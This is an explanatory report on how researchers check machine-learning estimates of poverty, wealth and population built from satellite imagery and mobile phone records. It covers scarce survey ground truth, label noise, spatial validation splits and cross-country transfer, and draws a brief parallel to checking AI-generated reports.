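# Checking Model Estimates Where Ground Truth Is Scarce: From Satellite Poverty Maps to AI Oversight

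## How poverty and population are estimated from satellites and phones

Governments and aid agencies need to know how many people live in each part of a country and how poor they are. Rich countries can usually get this information from censuses, tax records and regular surveys. In many low-income countries those sources are old, patchy or missing, so since the mid-2010s researchers have tried to fill the gaps with machine learning. They train a model to predict measured living standards from satellite images or mobile phone records, then run it on places that have no measurements. This produces maps of estimated wealth, poverty or population that can be as detailed as individual villages.

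Ground truth is the measurement that people accept as correct when they check such an estimate. For poverty, it usually comes from a household survey, which measures living standards in one of two ways. Consumption is the value of everything a household uses over a period, including food it grows for itself, usually given in dollars per person per day. Poor countries normally base their official poverty statistics on consumption, but measuring it takes a long interview. A wealth index takes less time to measure. Interviewers record whether the household has things like a metal roof or a refrigerator, and analysts combine the answers into one score. They usually weight the answers using principal component analysis, which finds the weights that make households' scores vary as much as possible. *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being*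 (Yeh, Perez and colleagues, 2020) compares the two measures in a few African countries and finds that they overlap only in part, with the index accounting for about half of the variation in consumption (on a logarithmic scale).

### Why ground truth is scarce

Yeh and colleagues found that between 2000 and 2016, most African countries went at least four years between nationally representative surveys of consumption or assets. They calculated that at that pace, a given African household would take part in a survey less than once in 1,000 years, roughly a hundredth of the American rate. A national survey can give a good national average without reaching most households, but it is less reliable for a single district or village, where it may have visited only a handful of homes or none.

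Between 2000 and 2010, 39 of the 59 African countries counted in *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty* (Jean, Burke and colleagues, 2016) ran fewer than two surveys fit for measuring national poverty, too few to show whether it had risen or fallen. Fourteen of them ran none. One reason is cost. A typical national household survey costs more than $1 million and takes 12 to 18 months, according to figures cited in *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata* (Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On, 2015). Another reason is political, as Jean and colleagues point out, because some governments see little benefit in documenting their own poor performance.

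Censuses, which try to count everyone, happen even less often. The Democratic Republic of Congo last completed one in 1984. Somalia held its last in 1986 and never published the results. Nigeria's last was in March 2006. Intelpoint's *Twelve African countries have gone at least a decade without completing* (2026) reports that twelve countries have not completed a census in at least a decade. Congo began fieldwork for a new census in September 2026, with a budget of nearly $200 million according to allAfrica's *Dans la capitale, le recensement de la population entre dans sa phase pratique* (2026). The headcount should follow in July 2027. Oeil d'Afrique's *Recensement RDC* (2026) reported that officials had started the preparatory mapping four times without finishing it, and that parts of North and South Kivu are outside the state's control.

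Census coverage has also fallen worldwide, from about 93% of the population in the previous round to 85% in the round held between 2015 and 2024, according to the United Nations Statistics Division's *Results from the Third UNSD Survey on the 2020 Round* (2025). Even a completed census can miss many people. *Disappearing people* (Espey, Tatem and Thomson, 2025) cites a follow-up survey suggesting that South Africa's 2022 census undercounted the population by up to 31%. It also cites a UN estimate that the latest round missed one in three Africans, including those in countries that cancelled their censuses.

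### The Demographic and Health Surveys after the 2025 cuts

Wealth maps rely heavily on a single source, the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS). The US Agency for International Development launched the programme in 1984 and remained its main funder. Over four decades it ran more than 450 surveys in over 90 countries, with standard questionnaires and free data. Early in 2025 the Trump administration cancelled the current contract, which was worth $236.8 million and was due to run until 2029 (Jerving, 2026, *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*). In *Written evidence* to a UK parliamentary committee, the Oxford researcher Abdel Ghany (2026) said the decision affected about 60 planned surveys, including work already in progress in 25 countries.

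The DHS programme has survived in a smaller form. The Gates Foundation gave it $39 million in July 2025 for the period to June 2028, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. By May 2026 ICF, which runs the surveys, had 15 under way and had released six new datasets in six months, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). This is more than many expected. As late as September 2025, Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) thought new DHS data unlikely in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*.

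Still, the emergency money pays to complete surveys in fewer than 15 priority countries. ICF has paused the revision of the core questionnaire, and much of the training and technical support for national statistical offices has stopped. At the end of August 2026, Abdel Ghany said the programme's future beyond the Gates grant was uncertain. A UN task force plans to report on long-term arrangements in March 2027.

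The surveys also matter beyond poverty mapping. PRB reports that they supplied 57% of the data on under-five mortality for the least developed countries in the UN's 2024 population estimates. For anyone who makes wealth maps, a gap in the surveys means having no recent data to train a model or to check whether it still works.

### From a survey to a map

The estimates start from household surveys. For their African map, Yeh and colleagues pooled DHS interviews with more than 500,000 households in 23 countries. The households came from 19,669 villages and neighbourhoods, called survey clusters, with about 25 households in each. In an invented village where interviewers visit three homes, a metal roof might count for 1 point and a motorcycle for 2. If one household has both (3 points), another has only the roof (1) and the third has only the motorcycle (2), their average, 2, becomes the village's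 ground-truth value. Researchers work with cluster averages largely because the public files give map coordinates only for clusters.

Next, researchers match each survey cluster to a satellite image. The match is inexact because survey agencies protect privacy by randomly shifting the published coordinates by up to 10 kilometres. Yeh and colleagues therefore used a square 6.72 kilometres on a side around the published point and assumed that the village lay inside it. Phone data allow a closer match because, with a subscriber's consent, researchers can link that person's survey answers to the phone operator's call detail records. These records show who called or texted whom, when, and through which tower.

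Each matched pair is a training example, with an image or a phone history as the input and a wealth value as the target. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its estimates come close to the surveyed values. A large model can achieve this by memorising the clusters, so a good fit on the training examples is little evidence that it will estimate well elsewhere. Researchers therefore keep some ground truth out of training and use it only for testing. These held-out data may be scattered villages or, in a stricter test, whole countries. When data are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation, in which they split the clusters into five groups, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every group has been used for testing.

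The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the ground truth that the estimates account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared distances of the true values from their average)

Suppose the surveyed wealth of four held-out villages is 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the model's estimates are 2, 2, 3 and 4. Guessing the true average, 3, for every village would give squared errors of 4, 1, 1 and 4, which total 10. The model's squared errors are 1, 0, 1 and 1, which total 3, so R² is 1 − 3/10 = 0.70. R² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for a model no better than guessing the average, and negative for a worse one.

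Many papers report the correlation r instead, or its square, and the difference can be large. For these four villages, the squared correlation is 0.91. Correlation measures only how close the points lie to some straight line, so it is high even though the model overestimated the wealth of the poorest village and underestimated that of the richest.

The last step is to run the model everywhere else, which costs little. Most African households never appear in a survey, but satellites capture a cloud-free image of where they live about once a week or more often. Population models follow much the same steps but use headcounts from small sample areas instead of wealth data. Espey and colleagues mention that such models have been used in Congo, where a census has not been possible.

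Aid programmes used simpler formulas of this kind long before anyone tried satellites. A proxy means test estimates a household's consumption from a few easily observed traits. For example, a made-up formula might start at $1.80 per person per day, add $0.60 for a metal roof and $0.90 for a motorcycle, and subtract $0.15 for each member of the household. It would estimate $2.40 for a family of six with both, while a full consumption interview might have found $2.10. The formula avoids the long interview, but someone still has to visit the household to record its traits. Phone and satellite models use existing data, which is why Togo's government could use phone records to choose recipients of emergency cash during the Covid-19 pandemic.

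### Phone records in Rwanda

Blumenstock and colleagues had records of billions of interactions on Rwanda's largest mobile network, but the records contained no information about anyone's wealth. So they surveyed a random sample of 856 subscribers across the country by phone, asking about possessions, housing and basic welfare. The respondents agreed to let the team link their answers to their phone records.

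Software then turned each person's log into several thousand measures, such as the volume and timing of calls, the shape of the person's network of contacts, and movement between towers. UW iSchool (2016) describes one telling habit, "flashing", in which a poorer person rings a wealthier friend and hangs up at once as a signal to call back. The researchers selected measures using the elastic net, a form of regression that drops those with no predictive value, rather than picking them by hand.

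In cross-validation, estimated and reported wealth correlated at r = 0.68, so the estimates explained about 46% of the variation in reported wealth and were fairly rough for any one person. The team then estimated the wealth of the network's other 1.5 million subscribers and averaged the results by district. Across Rwanda's 30 districts, these averages correlated at about 0.92 with wealth measured in a government Demographic and Health Survey (DHS) of 12,792 households. The correlation across 492 survey clusters was 0.79. Individual errors partly cancel in an average, so a model can estimate district wealth well even if its estimates for individuals are mediocre. Differences between urban and rural areas also raised the correlations, though the correlations persisted within each type of area.

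Phone records leave out people without phones, which could bias the estimates. However, the district correlation hardly changed when the comparison included them. The paper links this to phone ownership following similar patterns across Rwanda's regions. The result might differ in a country where whole regions lack phones.

The survey cost $12,000 and took four weeks. The 2009 phone data also matched the 2010 distribution of wealth better than the previous DHS, from 2007, did. But a model is often most useful where nobody can test it directly, and the most detailed maps, which showed groups of 5 to 15 subscribers, went unchecked. The authors acknowledged that no other dataset had enough geographic detail to verify them.

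### Night lights as a stepping stone

Phone records belong to companies, and researchers have to negotiate for them country by country. Jean and colleagues used only public data. Their difficulty was that image-recognition models normally train on enormous labelled collections, while a household survey covers only a few hundred locations. Night-time brightness is recorded for the entire globe and roughly follows economic activity. But nearly all very poor places are dark, so brightness alone is little help in telling which are poorer.

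Their solution was to use the lights as an intermediate target, in three steps:

1. They started from a convolutional neural network, a type of model suited to images, that had already trained on ordinary photographs in 1,000 categories and could pick out edges and corners.
2. They retrained it to predict from a daytime satellite image how bright the same spot is at night. Training labels for this are practically unlimited. The network came to respond to roads, water, farmland and built-up areas, although nobody had labelled these.
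3. They kept the image features the network had developed and fitted a ridge regression, a linear formula with a penalty on large weights, from those features to surveyed consumption or wealth.

Only the third step used scarce ground truth. In cross-validation, the estimates explained 37 to 55% of the variation in consumption between clusters in Nigeria, Tanzania, Uganda and Malawi. They explained 55 to 75% of the variation in asset wealth in those four countries and Rwanda. To check that this was not due to chance, the team shuffled the images among the survey locations and retrained the model 1,000 times. None of the models trained on shuffled images performed nearly as well as the original.

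The new method's advantage over night lights alone was smallest among the poorest clusters, where it would have been most useful. It raised R² by an average of 0.10 among clusters below twice the $1.90 poverty line, but by only 0.04 among clusters below the line itself. Yeh and colleagues later saw a similar pattern in their model, which was better at distinguishing wealthier villages from poor ones than poor villages from nearly poor ones. A high R² across a whole country, including its capital, may therefore not show whether the map will help an aid agency choose between two poor districts.

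Later work dropped the intermediate step. Yeh and colleagues trained a single model to predict surveyed wealth directly from daytime and nighttime images. It outperformed the three-step method even when trained on fewer than 1,000 clusters, and it explained about 70% of the variation in wealth in countries not used in training. In 2025, Pettersson and colleagues cited published values approaching 80%.

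### The same shortage in AI

People who rely on AI systems now face a similar problem. Language models produce code, analyses and reports much faster than experts can check them, so people have to judge the rest from a few checked answers. The DHS programme, for example, is developing an AI tool that drafts the long final reports on its surveys. The developers tested it on Lesotho, whose report they had kept out of the training data. According to PRB, the tool's 16-chapter draft was 86% accurate when compared with the real report. Its accuracy may differ for Nigeria or Kenya, and mapmakers have been asking the same kind of question about unsurveyed villages for a decade.

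## Choosing the ground truth and measuring its errors

A model's measured accuracy depends on what the checker compares its estimates with. A model may estimate household wealth quite well and still be useless for finding families who are short of food. The checker therefore has to decide which measurement to treat as true, and then find out how inaccurate that measurement is.

### Wealth, consumption and hunger in phone records

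In *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) tested the same phone-based method against several ground truths in four countries. They linked survey answers to phone records for 528 people in one rural area of Afghanistan, 773 across Côte d'Ivoire, 4,345 across Togo and 5,469 in Malawi's five largest cities. Software turned each person's records into about 2,000 measures. The researchers trained three types of model on these measures and chose the best one using some held-out data. They then scored it on a separate set, because the model that scores best in any such comparison is partly lucky, so the score that got it chosen is probably too high.

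The table shows the lowest and highest correlation between estimated and surveyed values in any of the countries.

| Measure of well-being | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth (asset index) | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Multidimensional poverty (several kinds of deprivation combined) | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Consumption | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Household size | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Mental health | 0.01 | 0.23 |
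| Food security | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Income | −0.01 | 0.03 |

These figures are correlations, and R² can be no higher than their squares. In Togo, where the models did best, the correlation was 0.59, so the estimates accounted for at most 35% of the variation in wealth between people. In Afghanistan, they accounted for at most 4%. For food security, the highest correlation was 0.17, which gives a maximum of 3%.

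The World Bank's *Mobile phone data for poverty targeting*, by the same researchers, explains the ranking by how quickly each measure changes. Phone habits correlate with stable, long-term living standards, while income and access to food can change within a season. The paper concludes that phone data suit programmes for the chronically poor. A government looking for families who have just lost a harvest would need to test its model against food security, even if the model predicts wealth well.

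Accuracy rose quickly over the first 1,000 to 2,000 people surveyed, then more slowly, and was still rising at about 4,500. The mix of people mattered at least as much as the number. Malawi had the largest sample, but its models did worse than Togo's, probably because everyone in the Malawian sample lived in a city. When Aiken and colleagues restricted the two national samples to urban residents, the correlations for wealth fell from 0.44–0.60 to 0.33–0.51. With only rural residents, they were 0.32–0.37. As in Rwanda, part of the models' accuracy on a national sample comes from distinguishing urban from rural people. All these figures apply only to people with phones.

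The poor results for food security may mean that people's phone use contains little information about hunger, or that the survey measures hunger badly. In the second case, even a perfect model would get a low score.

### How noisy labels lower the score

In machine learning, the ground-truth values used to train or test a model are known as labels. A label is noisy if it contains random error. A mother may forget some of last week's spending, or the 25 households that interviewers visit may happen to be richer than the rest of the village. The reliability of a set of labels is the share of their variation that is real:

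reliability = V ÷ (V + N)

Here V is the variance of the true values (their average squared distance from their own mean) and N is the variance of the noise. If the noise is independent, meaning unrelated to both the true values and the model's errors, then:

measured R² = true R² × reliability

This follows from the definition of R². Let E be the model's average squared error against the truth. Noise adds N to that error and also adds N to the variation in the labels, so:

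measured R² = 1 − (E + N) ÷ (V + N) = (V − E) ÷ (V + N) = (1 − E/V) × V ÷ (V + N)

Suppose four villages have true wealth of 2, 2, 6 and 6, and a perfect model estimates those values exactly. The survey is off by 1 in each village, alternately too high and too low, and records 3, 1, 7 and 5. The model's squared errors against these labels total 4. The labels' squared distances from their average of 4 total 20. The perfect model therefore scores 1 − 4/20 = 0.80. The formula gives the same answer, because V is 4, N is 1 and the reliability is 4/5.

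With these labels, a model whose true R² is 0.75 would score 0.60. The same survey error lowers scores more in a population whose members are more alike. If V were 1 instead of 4, reliability would fall to 0.5, and no model could be expected to score higher. This may partly explain the weak results in rural Afghanistan, though Aiken and colleagues did not measure the reliability of their surveys.

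The formula fails when the model and the labels share errors. Suppose interviewers regularly miss the poorest homes in the slums, and a model learns from their surveys. Its wealth estimates for slums will be too high, but they will agree with the labels, which are too high for the same reason. This agreement raises the model's measured score. The formula also doesn't show whether the checker chose the right measurement. An asset index can be very reliable, in that a second visit would produce the same result, and still be a poor measure of hunger.

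### How much of the error belongs to the survey in Africa

Yeh and colleagues tried to find out how much label noise had lowered their satellite model's score. In countries the model had not trained on, its R² averaged about 0.70 across surveys and was 0.67 with all 19,669 villages pooled. R² was at least 0.50 in every country, and it rose to 0.83 for district averages.

That leaves about 30% of the variation between villages unexplained. To check whether survey error explained part of this, Yeh and colleagues built a wealth index from census data and compared it, district by district, with both the survey and the satellite estimates. Eight of the 23 countries, including Malawi, Senegal and Tanzania, had held a census within four years of a survey, with questions about nearly the same possessions. The public census files covered about 2.2 million households in 656 districts. The survey matched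 the census only slightly better than the satellite estimates did.

This is good evidence that the survey contains a fair amount of noise. If the survey were almost free of error and the model were not, the survey should have matched the census much better. But the test was easier for the model than it may seem. The public census files identify only districts, so nobody could check individual villages. The survey was also not designed to give reliable district figures, and some districts had few surveyed villages, so the model was being compared with fairly weak estimates there. And because the survey and the census covered the same possessions, their agreement is not evidence that those possessions are a good measure of poverty.

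The paper also compares district averages from the DHS with those of a similar index built from the Living Standards Measurement Study, a World Bank survey programme. The squared correlation was only 0.60, although both surveys were measuring much the same thing. When two sets of labels have independent noise, their squared correlation equals the product of their reliabilities. If the two surveys were equally noisy, each would have a reliability of about 0.77 (the square root of 0.60). The DHS is probably more reliable than that, because the other survey interviewed only about six households per village, a quarter as many as the DHS.

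Another source of error was that the published coordinates were shifted to protect privacy, by up to 2 kilometres in towns and 10 kilometres in the countryside. If a village is shifted by more than 4.75 kilometres, it does not appear in its own satellite image, and the model has to estimate its wealth from a picture of somewhere else.

Researchers outside the survey programme can't undo the shifts, but they can add more. Yeh and colleagues moved the training locations by further random distances and retrained the model, then repeated this with larger and larger shifts. They tested each model both with and without extra shifts to the test villages' locations. Accuracy fell as the shifts grew, but much more slowly when the test locations were not shifted further. It seems the model could still learn from badly placed examples, and most of the loss came from testing it on them.

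The researchers then extrapolated the trend back to zero displacement. They estimated that the original displacement lowered the model's R² by about 0.07, which would put its real R² near 0.77. This assumes that the trend continues in the range they could not observe. Even so, it is a much stronger argument than just noting that the locations are imprecise, because it quantifies the effect.

All of this concerns differences between places. The model did far worse at explaining changes in wealth over time.

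### Testing against known poverty rates in Mexico

Researchers can deal with label noise more directly by finding a place where the truth is known. Corral, Henderson and Segovia (2025), in *Poverty mapping in the age of machine learning*, did this with Mexico's 2015 Intercensal Survey, which is large enough to treat as a full census. *Poverty Mapping in Off-Census Years*, a World Bank guide, describes a dataset of 3.9 million households in 1,865 municipalities, built from the same survey. The dataset includes each household's income, so researchers can calculate each municipality's poverty rate instead of estimating it.

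Corral and colleagues then set most of this information aside. They drew 500 samples from their "census", each similar to an ordinary household survey, and used each one to make poverty maps by several methods. The repetition let them separate bias from random error. Suppose the true poverty rate in a municipality is 40%, and a method's 500 estimates average 46% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The bias is 6 points, and it would remain however many samples the researchers drew. The scatter around the average comes from chance differences between samples. The mean squared error is the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard deviation, 6² + 3² = 45.

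Most machine-learning poverty maps come with a much simpler check, an R² or a correlation with poverty rates calculated directly from a survey. In the World Bank's *Can machine learning help us create a better poverty map?*, Corral, Henderson and Segovia explain that this check can mislead, partly because the direct rates are noisy. If half the households in a municipality are poor and the survey visits 20 households at random, chance alone will typically put the surveyed rate off by about 11 percentage points.

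These scores can also miss systematic error. Imagine three municipalities with true poverty rates of 20%, 40% and 60%, and a model that estimates 40%, 60% and 80%. The correlation is 1, although every estimate is 20 points too high. The squared correlation, which some papers report as R², is also 1, but the R² formula itself gives 1 − 1,200/800 = −0.5.

Independent noise multiplies every model's R² by the same reliability, so on average it leaves the ranking of models intact. But with few test areas, chance can still put the wrong model first, and a squared correlation may favour a biased model over a less biased one. The World Bank article warns that a checker who relies on these scores may pick the wrong map.

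In Mexico, the researchers tried gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that adds up many small models, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before. They gave it municipal averages from the census, public geographic data, or both. It could not produce suitable estimates from the geographic data alone. An earlier World Bank presentation, *small area estimation for SDG monitoring* (2022), reports that gradient boosting had smaller errors with census averages alone than with both.

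Assessments of machine learning have become harsher over time. The World Bank guide found gradient boosting unbiased when it used census averages, and the article said it could rival traditional methods if the data were good enough. In the 2025 paper, Corral and colleagues conclude that the modern approach does worse than traditional methods, mainly because satellite and similar data predict poverty only weakly. They also find that machine learning gives more biased estimates than traditional methods using the same data, and that the bias is worst for the poorest areas, which an aid programme most needs to find.

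This result may not hold for countries without a recent census, because the traditional methods that did best typically fit a model to survey households and then apply it to the census record of every household. Congo has had no such records since 1984. A network trained on the images themselves, like the one Yeh and colleagues built, might also have done better than the Mexican models, which used municipal summaries of geographic data.

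*Small Area Estimation of Monetary Poverty in Mexico Using Satellite Imagery* (Newhouse, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) reported a more favourable result in the same country. Combining satellite data with an ordinary household survey gave better municipal poverty estimates than the survey alone. According to eTrade for all's *How data integration can improve socioeconomic measurement*, the survey-only estimates correlated at 0.80 with the 2015 intercensal figures, and adding geographic data raised this to 0.86. However, the 2022 working-paper version by Newhouse, Merfeld and colleagues found the combined estimates less accurate than ones made for 2010 from household census data.

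The two Mexican results are compatible, because satellite data can improve on a thin survey and still be a poor substitute for a census. But it can be hard to tell which statistical method is best, even when the true rates are known. Dang, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alternative Approaches to Small Area Estimation of Poverty*, found that no method was best everywhere and that comparisons in Mexico depend on how researchers handle the survey's sample weights, which correct for some households being more likely to be interviewed than others. Using the weights without rescaling them made linear models look much worse than they were.

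### Telling noisy labels from a bad model

Yeh and colleagues had evidence that their model was better than its score indicated, while Corral and colleagues showed that models which pass the usual checks may be worse than they look. Anyone defending a weak model can cite the first finding and blame the labels, so it matters how much evidence they have that the labels are at fault.

Suppose a model has a measured R² of 0.50. If the labels have a reliability of 0.90, the model's true R² is 0.56, and most of the shortfall comes from the model's errors. If the reliability is 0.64, the true R² is 0.78. If someone assumes a reliability of 0.50, the corrected R² is 1.00. The formula can make almost any model look accurate unless the reliability is measured separately.

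Mexico has a large intercensal survey against which to check its ordinary one. If the intercensal figures are close to the truth, the ordinary survey's correlation of 0.80 with them implies a reliability of 0.64 for its municipal poverty rates. A perfect map scored against the ordinary survey would then reach an R² of only about 0.64. A map that scored 0.30 would have a true R² of about 0.47, so errors in the survey would explain some of its shortfall but not most of it. Where no large survey exists, a second, independent survey of the same places can serve instead, as with the two African surveys.

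Another way to find out is to collect better labels for a few places. Suppose wealth varies as much between households in a typical village as it does between villages. Sampling error alone then limits reliability to 1 ÷ (1 + 1/6) = 0.86 with six interviews per village, and to 0.96 with 25. A model that scores 0.60 against the smaller samples should therefore score about 0.67 against the larger ones. If the score hardly changes, small samples were not the main problem. Any remaining gap is due to the model, or to faults in the survey that more interviews cannot fix.

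This test could answer a question that Yeh and colleagues left open. Their model did somewhat worse in places where rich and poor households live side by side. They suggested that wealth in such places may be harder to judge from satellite images, and that an average from 25 interviews is less accurate there. Extra interviews in some of those villages would reduce the second problem but not the first.

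The pattern of the errors can also help, although it is easy to misread. *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping* (2026) reports that models overestimated welfare in poor and rural areas and underestimated it in rich and urban ones. Shrinkage, the tendency of predictions to lie closer to the average than the true values do, can produce this pattern, but so can noisy labels. In the four-village example, the village with the lowest label, 1, has a true wealth of 2. The perfect model predicts 2, so it appears to overestimate the poorest village's wealth. It also appears to underestimate the wealth of the richest village, which has a label of 7 and a true wealth of 6.

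To avoid this problem, a checker can group places by something that does not depend on the noisy label, such as whether they are rural or urban. Independent noise should cancel out within a large group, so if a model's estimates are still too high for rural areas on average, random survey error is not a good explanation. In Mexico, the researchers could also sort municipalities by their known poverty rates. The bias remained and was largest in the poorest municipalities.

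## Testing a model on places unlike its training data

A test can mislead even when its labels are excellent, because the score also depends on which places researchers hold out for testing. Most researchers choose these places at random, so the test villages are scattered among the training villages, often only a few kilometres away.

Nearby villages tend to be about equally rich, a pattern that statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. A model can therefore score well on a test village by recognising its surroundings, even if it has learned nothing that would work elsewhere. *Micro-Estimates of Wealth for all Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case in which one town covers two adjacent map cells, one in the training data and the other in the test set. A flexible model can learn to recognise the town and predict the same wealth for the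 second cell as for the first.

Suppose four towns have true wealth of 1, 5, 3 and 7, and their suburbs have wealth of 2, 4, 4 and 6. The first two towns are close together, and so are the last two. A crude model copies the wealth of the nearest place in its training data. If it trains on the suburbs, it is off by 1 for every town. Its squared errors add up to 4, and the squared differences between the towns' wealth and their average add up to 20, so R² is 1 − 4/20 = 0.80. Suppose the checker also removes a town's own suburb before testing the model on that town. The model then copies from the neighbouring town's suburb, so its estimates become 4, 2, 6 and 4. Each is off by 3, and R² falls to −0.80.

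The inputs can also overlap. Chi and colleagues matched each rural village to a block of map cells 9.6 kilometres across to allow for the shifted survey coordinates, so two villages 3 kilometres apart can share half or more of their blocks. Repeated observations of one place cause the same problem. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026), which estimates the trade passing through ports each month, always holds out whole ports so that a model can't train on a port's March images and be tested on its April ones.

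### Matching the split to the use

There are several stricter ways to divide the data, and each imitates a different use of the model.

| Split | How to make it | Use it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Assign the surveyed villages to cross-validation groups by lot | Filling gaps between surveyed villages |
| Spatial block | Pick a random cell, train on the 80% of cells nearest to it and test on the rest | Mapping a part of the country that surveyors could not reach |
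| Checkerboard | Divide the map into squares, train on the black ones, test on the white ones, then repeat with larger squares | Mapping districts that a survey skipped |
| Leave one out | Hold out a whole region or country, train on the others, and repeat for each | Mapping a region or country that has no survey |
| Later years | Train on surveys up to a certain year and test on later ones | Using an old survey to map the present |

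The checkerboard produces a curve of accuracy against distance from the training data, instead of a single score. With small squares, every test cell is close to a training cell. Larger squares increase the typical distance, which shows how quickly accuracy falls. Test cells along the edges still touch training cells, so it helps to leave an empty strip between the squares.

A stricter split isn't always better, though. If a survey covered a random sample of a country's villages, the unsurveyed villages are typically about as close to a surveyed village as the surveyed ones are to each other. A random split then imitates the real task quite well. In the example of the four towns, copying from the suburbs is a good method if every unsurveyed town has a surveyed suburb. The right score is then 0.80, and a checker who reports −0.80 has tested the model on a task it won't be used for.

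This defence works for much of Nigeria, for example, where the latest DHS that Chi and colleagues used covered only 13.8% of wards, the country's smallest administrative units. It doesn't work for areas that surveyors avoided because of fighting, or for countries with no survey at all. *Evaluation challenges for geospatial ML* (2023) notes that researchers increasingly design their models for use outside the regions where they have labels. A random split doesn't test how well those models perform there.

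### How quickly accuracy falls with distance

In *What Can Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning Measure?*, Proctor, Carleton and colleagues (2025) tried to predict 115 social and environmental variables from a single composite satellite image of the Earth. The image accounted for about half of the variation on average. For example, the R² was 0.55 for both female literacy and bird diversity.

They used MOSAIKS, a method that Rolf, Proctor and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Generalizable and Accessible Approach to Machine Learning with Global Satellite Imagery*. Software converts each image into a list of numbers once, and researchers then fit a simple regression from those numbers to whatever they want to predict. Retraining a model for every size of checkerboard therefore takes little computation. The slides *MOSAIKS* report a comparison within the United States in which training took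 two minutes on a laptop, while training a neural network took 7.9 hours on a cloud server.

The checkerboard results were much worse than those from a random split. The median R² across the 115 variables fell from 0.44 to 0.22 as the training and test cells moved apart, according to Dell and Rambachan (2026) in *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, a lecture for the US National Bureau of Economic Research. An R² of 0.44 means the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 25% smaller than from guessing the average everywhere. At 0.22, it is only 12% smaller.

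Part of such a fall in accuracy occurs because the model no longer has nearby training examples to rely on. The link between the image and the outcome may also change from place to place. A metal roof might be a sign of wealth in one region and something nearly everyone has in another. In vegetation mapping, *Spatial Generalization of Satellite Image Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) points out that climate, soil and elevation affect how a plant reflects light and when it grows, so the same crop can look different between regions.

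*Spatial Generalization* reports that researchers have measured the drop in accuracy in new regions for older crop classifiers, both within countries and across Europe, but rarely for foundation models that use series of satellite images. Foundation models are large models trained on huge collections of images for reuse in many tasks. One obstacle is that the test needs labels that follow the same definitions in several regions. Some forest datasets, for example, label only pure stands of a species, while others label a mixed stand by its dominant species.

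### From Kenya to Ethiopia

Dell and Rambachan also ran their own transfer test. They trained a model on 1,064 survey clusters from Kenya's 2022 DHS to predict a 14-component index of living standards covering housing, infrastructure, assets and access to financial services. They then tested it on held-out Kenyan clusters, a block in western Kenya, an earlier Kenyan survey, and Ethiopia.

They reported the share of the model's predictive gain that it lost in each new setting. A loss of 0% means that the model does as well as in its original sample, and 100% means that it does no better than guessing the new sample's average. One formula that gives this scale is:

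gain lost = 1 − (R² in the new setting ÷ R² in the original setting)

A model whose R² falls from 0.60 to 0.12 has lost 80% of its gain. If R² becomes negative, the loss exceeds 100%.

The losses were modest within Kenya, but in Ethiopia roughly 80% of the gain disappeared, and in the worst case the predictions were less accurate than predicting the sample average everywhere. The two countries are neighbours, so this was not an extreme test.

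Differences in training data may explain why this result differs from that of Yeh and colleagues, whose African model kept an R² of about 0.70 in countries outside its training data. Their model was trained on many countries, and Dell and Rambachan's only on Kenya. Chi and colleagues found that models trained on a single country work best in neighbouring countries and in ones with similar characteristics, which suggests that a varied training set helps because it is more likely to include a country similar to the new one.

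Another possible reason is that a model trained on Kenyan data ranks Ethiopian villages well but overestimates the wealth of all of them, which lowers R² but not a correlation. This error would distort comparisons between the two countries but would be much less serious for finding the poorest villages in Ethiopia, and a few local measurements could correct it. The gain-lost figure does not distinguish this error from a wrong ranking, so a checker should report a rank correlation (which compares only the order of the places) next to R².

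Dell and Rambachan trained a forest-cover model on map cells in Uganda from 2017 to 2020, then tested it in a western region and in the years 2021 to 2024. The losses grew with the time since training, and were larger still when the region also changed. A checker who tests a new region and a new year separately may therefore underestimate the model's error when both change.

More elaborate statistics have not solved the problem. *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping* tested methods in East Africa that account for location. These methods improved accuracy overall but made little difference in the areas where models had done worst.

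### Haiti, Nepal and outcomes other than wealth

Head, Manguin and colleagues (2017) gave an early warning that success with African wealth might not carry over. In *Can Human Development be Measured with Satellite Imagery?*, they applied the night-lights method of Jean and colleagues in Rwanda, Nigeria, Haiti and Nepal. They refitted the model in each country and used random splits, which made the test easier than applying a model trained in one country to another.

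For wealth, the method worked fairly well in all four countries. R² was 0.74 in both Rwanda and Nigeria, 0.64 in Nepal and 0.51 in Haiti. Other outcomes were less predictable. R² for the number of mosquito nets per household was 0.63 in Nepal but only 0.05 in Haiti. For children's weight relative to their height, a measure of malnutrition, it never exceeded 0.11. For access to electricity, it ranged from 0.69 in Rwanda to 0.24 in Nepal. Head and colleagues suspected that the usual link between electrification and night lights broke down in Nepal because the country is sparsely populated but widely electrified.

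Noisy labels may explain some of these low scores. The wealth index combines many questions, which averages out some of the noise, while most of the other outcomes depend on a single question. Even so, the method's performance on wealth was a poor predictor of its performance on nutrition.

The experiments also showed that testing in only one country can miss poor tuning. A simplified training procedure that relied on default settings reached an R² of 0.71 for wealth in Rwanda, close to the final 0.74, but only 0.53 in Nigeria and 0.35 in Nepal. The most important setting was the penalty on large weights in the final regression.

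### A wealth map for 135 countries

Chi and colleagues attempted to map wealth on a much larger scale, across every low- and middle-income country, in about 19 million cells 2.4 kilometres wide. The inputs included satellite images, maps of roads and terrain, and Facebook data on mobile towers and devices. The training data came from DHS interviews with nearly 1.5 million households in 66,819 villages and neighbourhoods across 56 countries. The other 79 countries had no survey in the training data.

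The model was scored with random, spatial block and leave-one-country-out splits. The average R² was 0.56 with spatial blocks and up to 0.70 with the most lenient split. Most of the analysis used spatial blocks, even though this gave lower scores.

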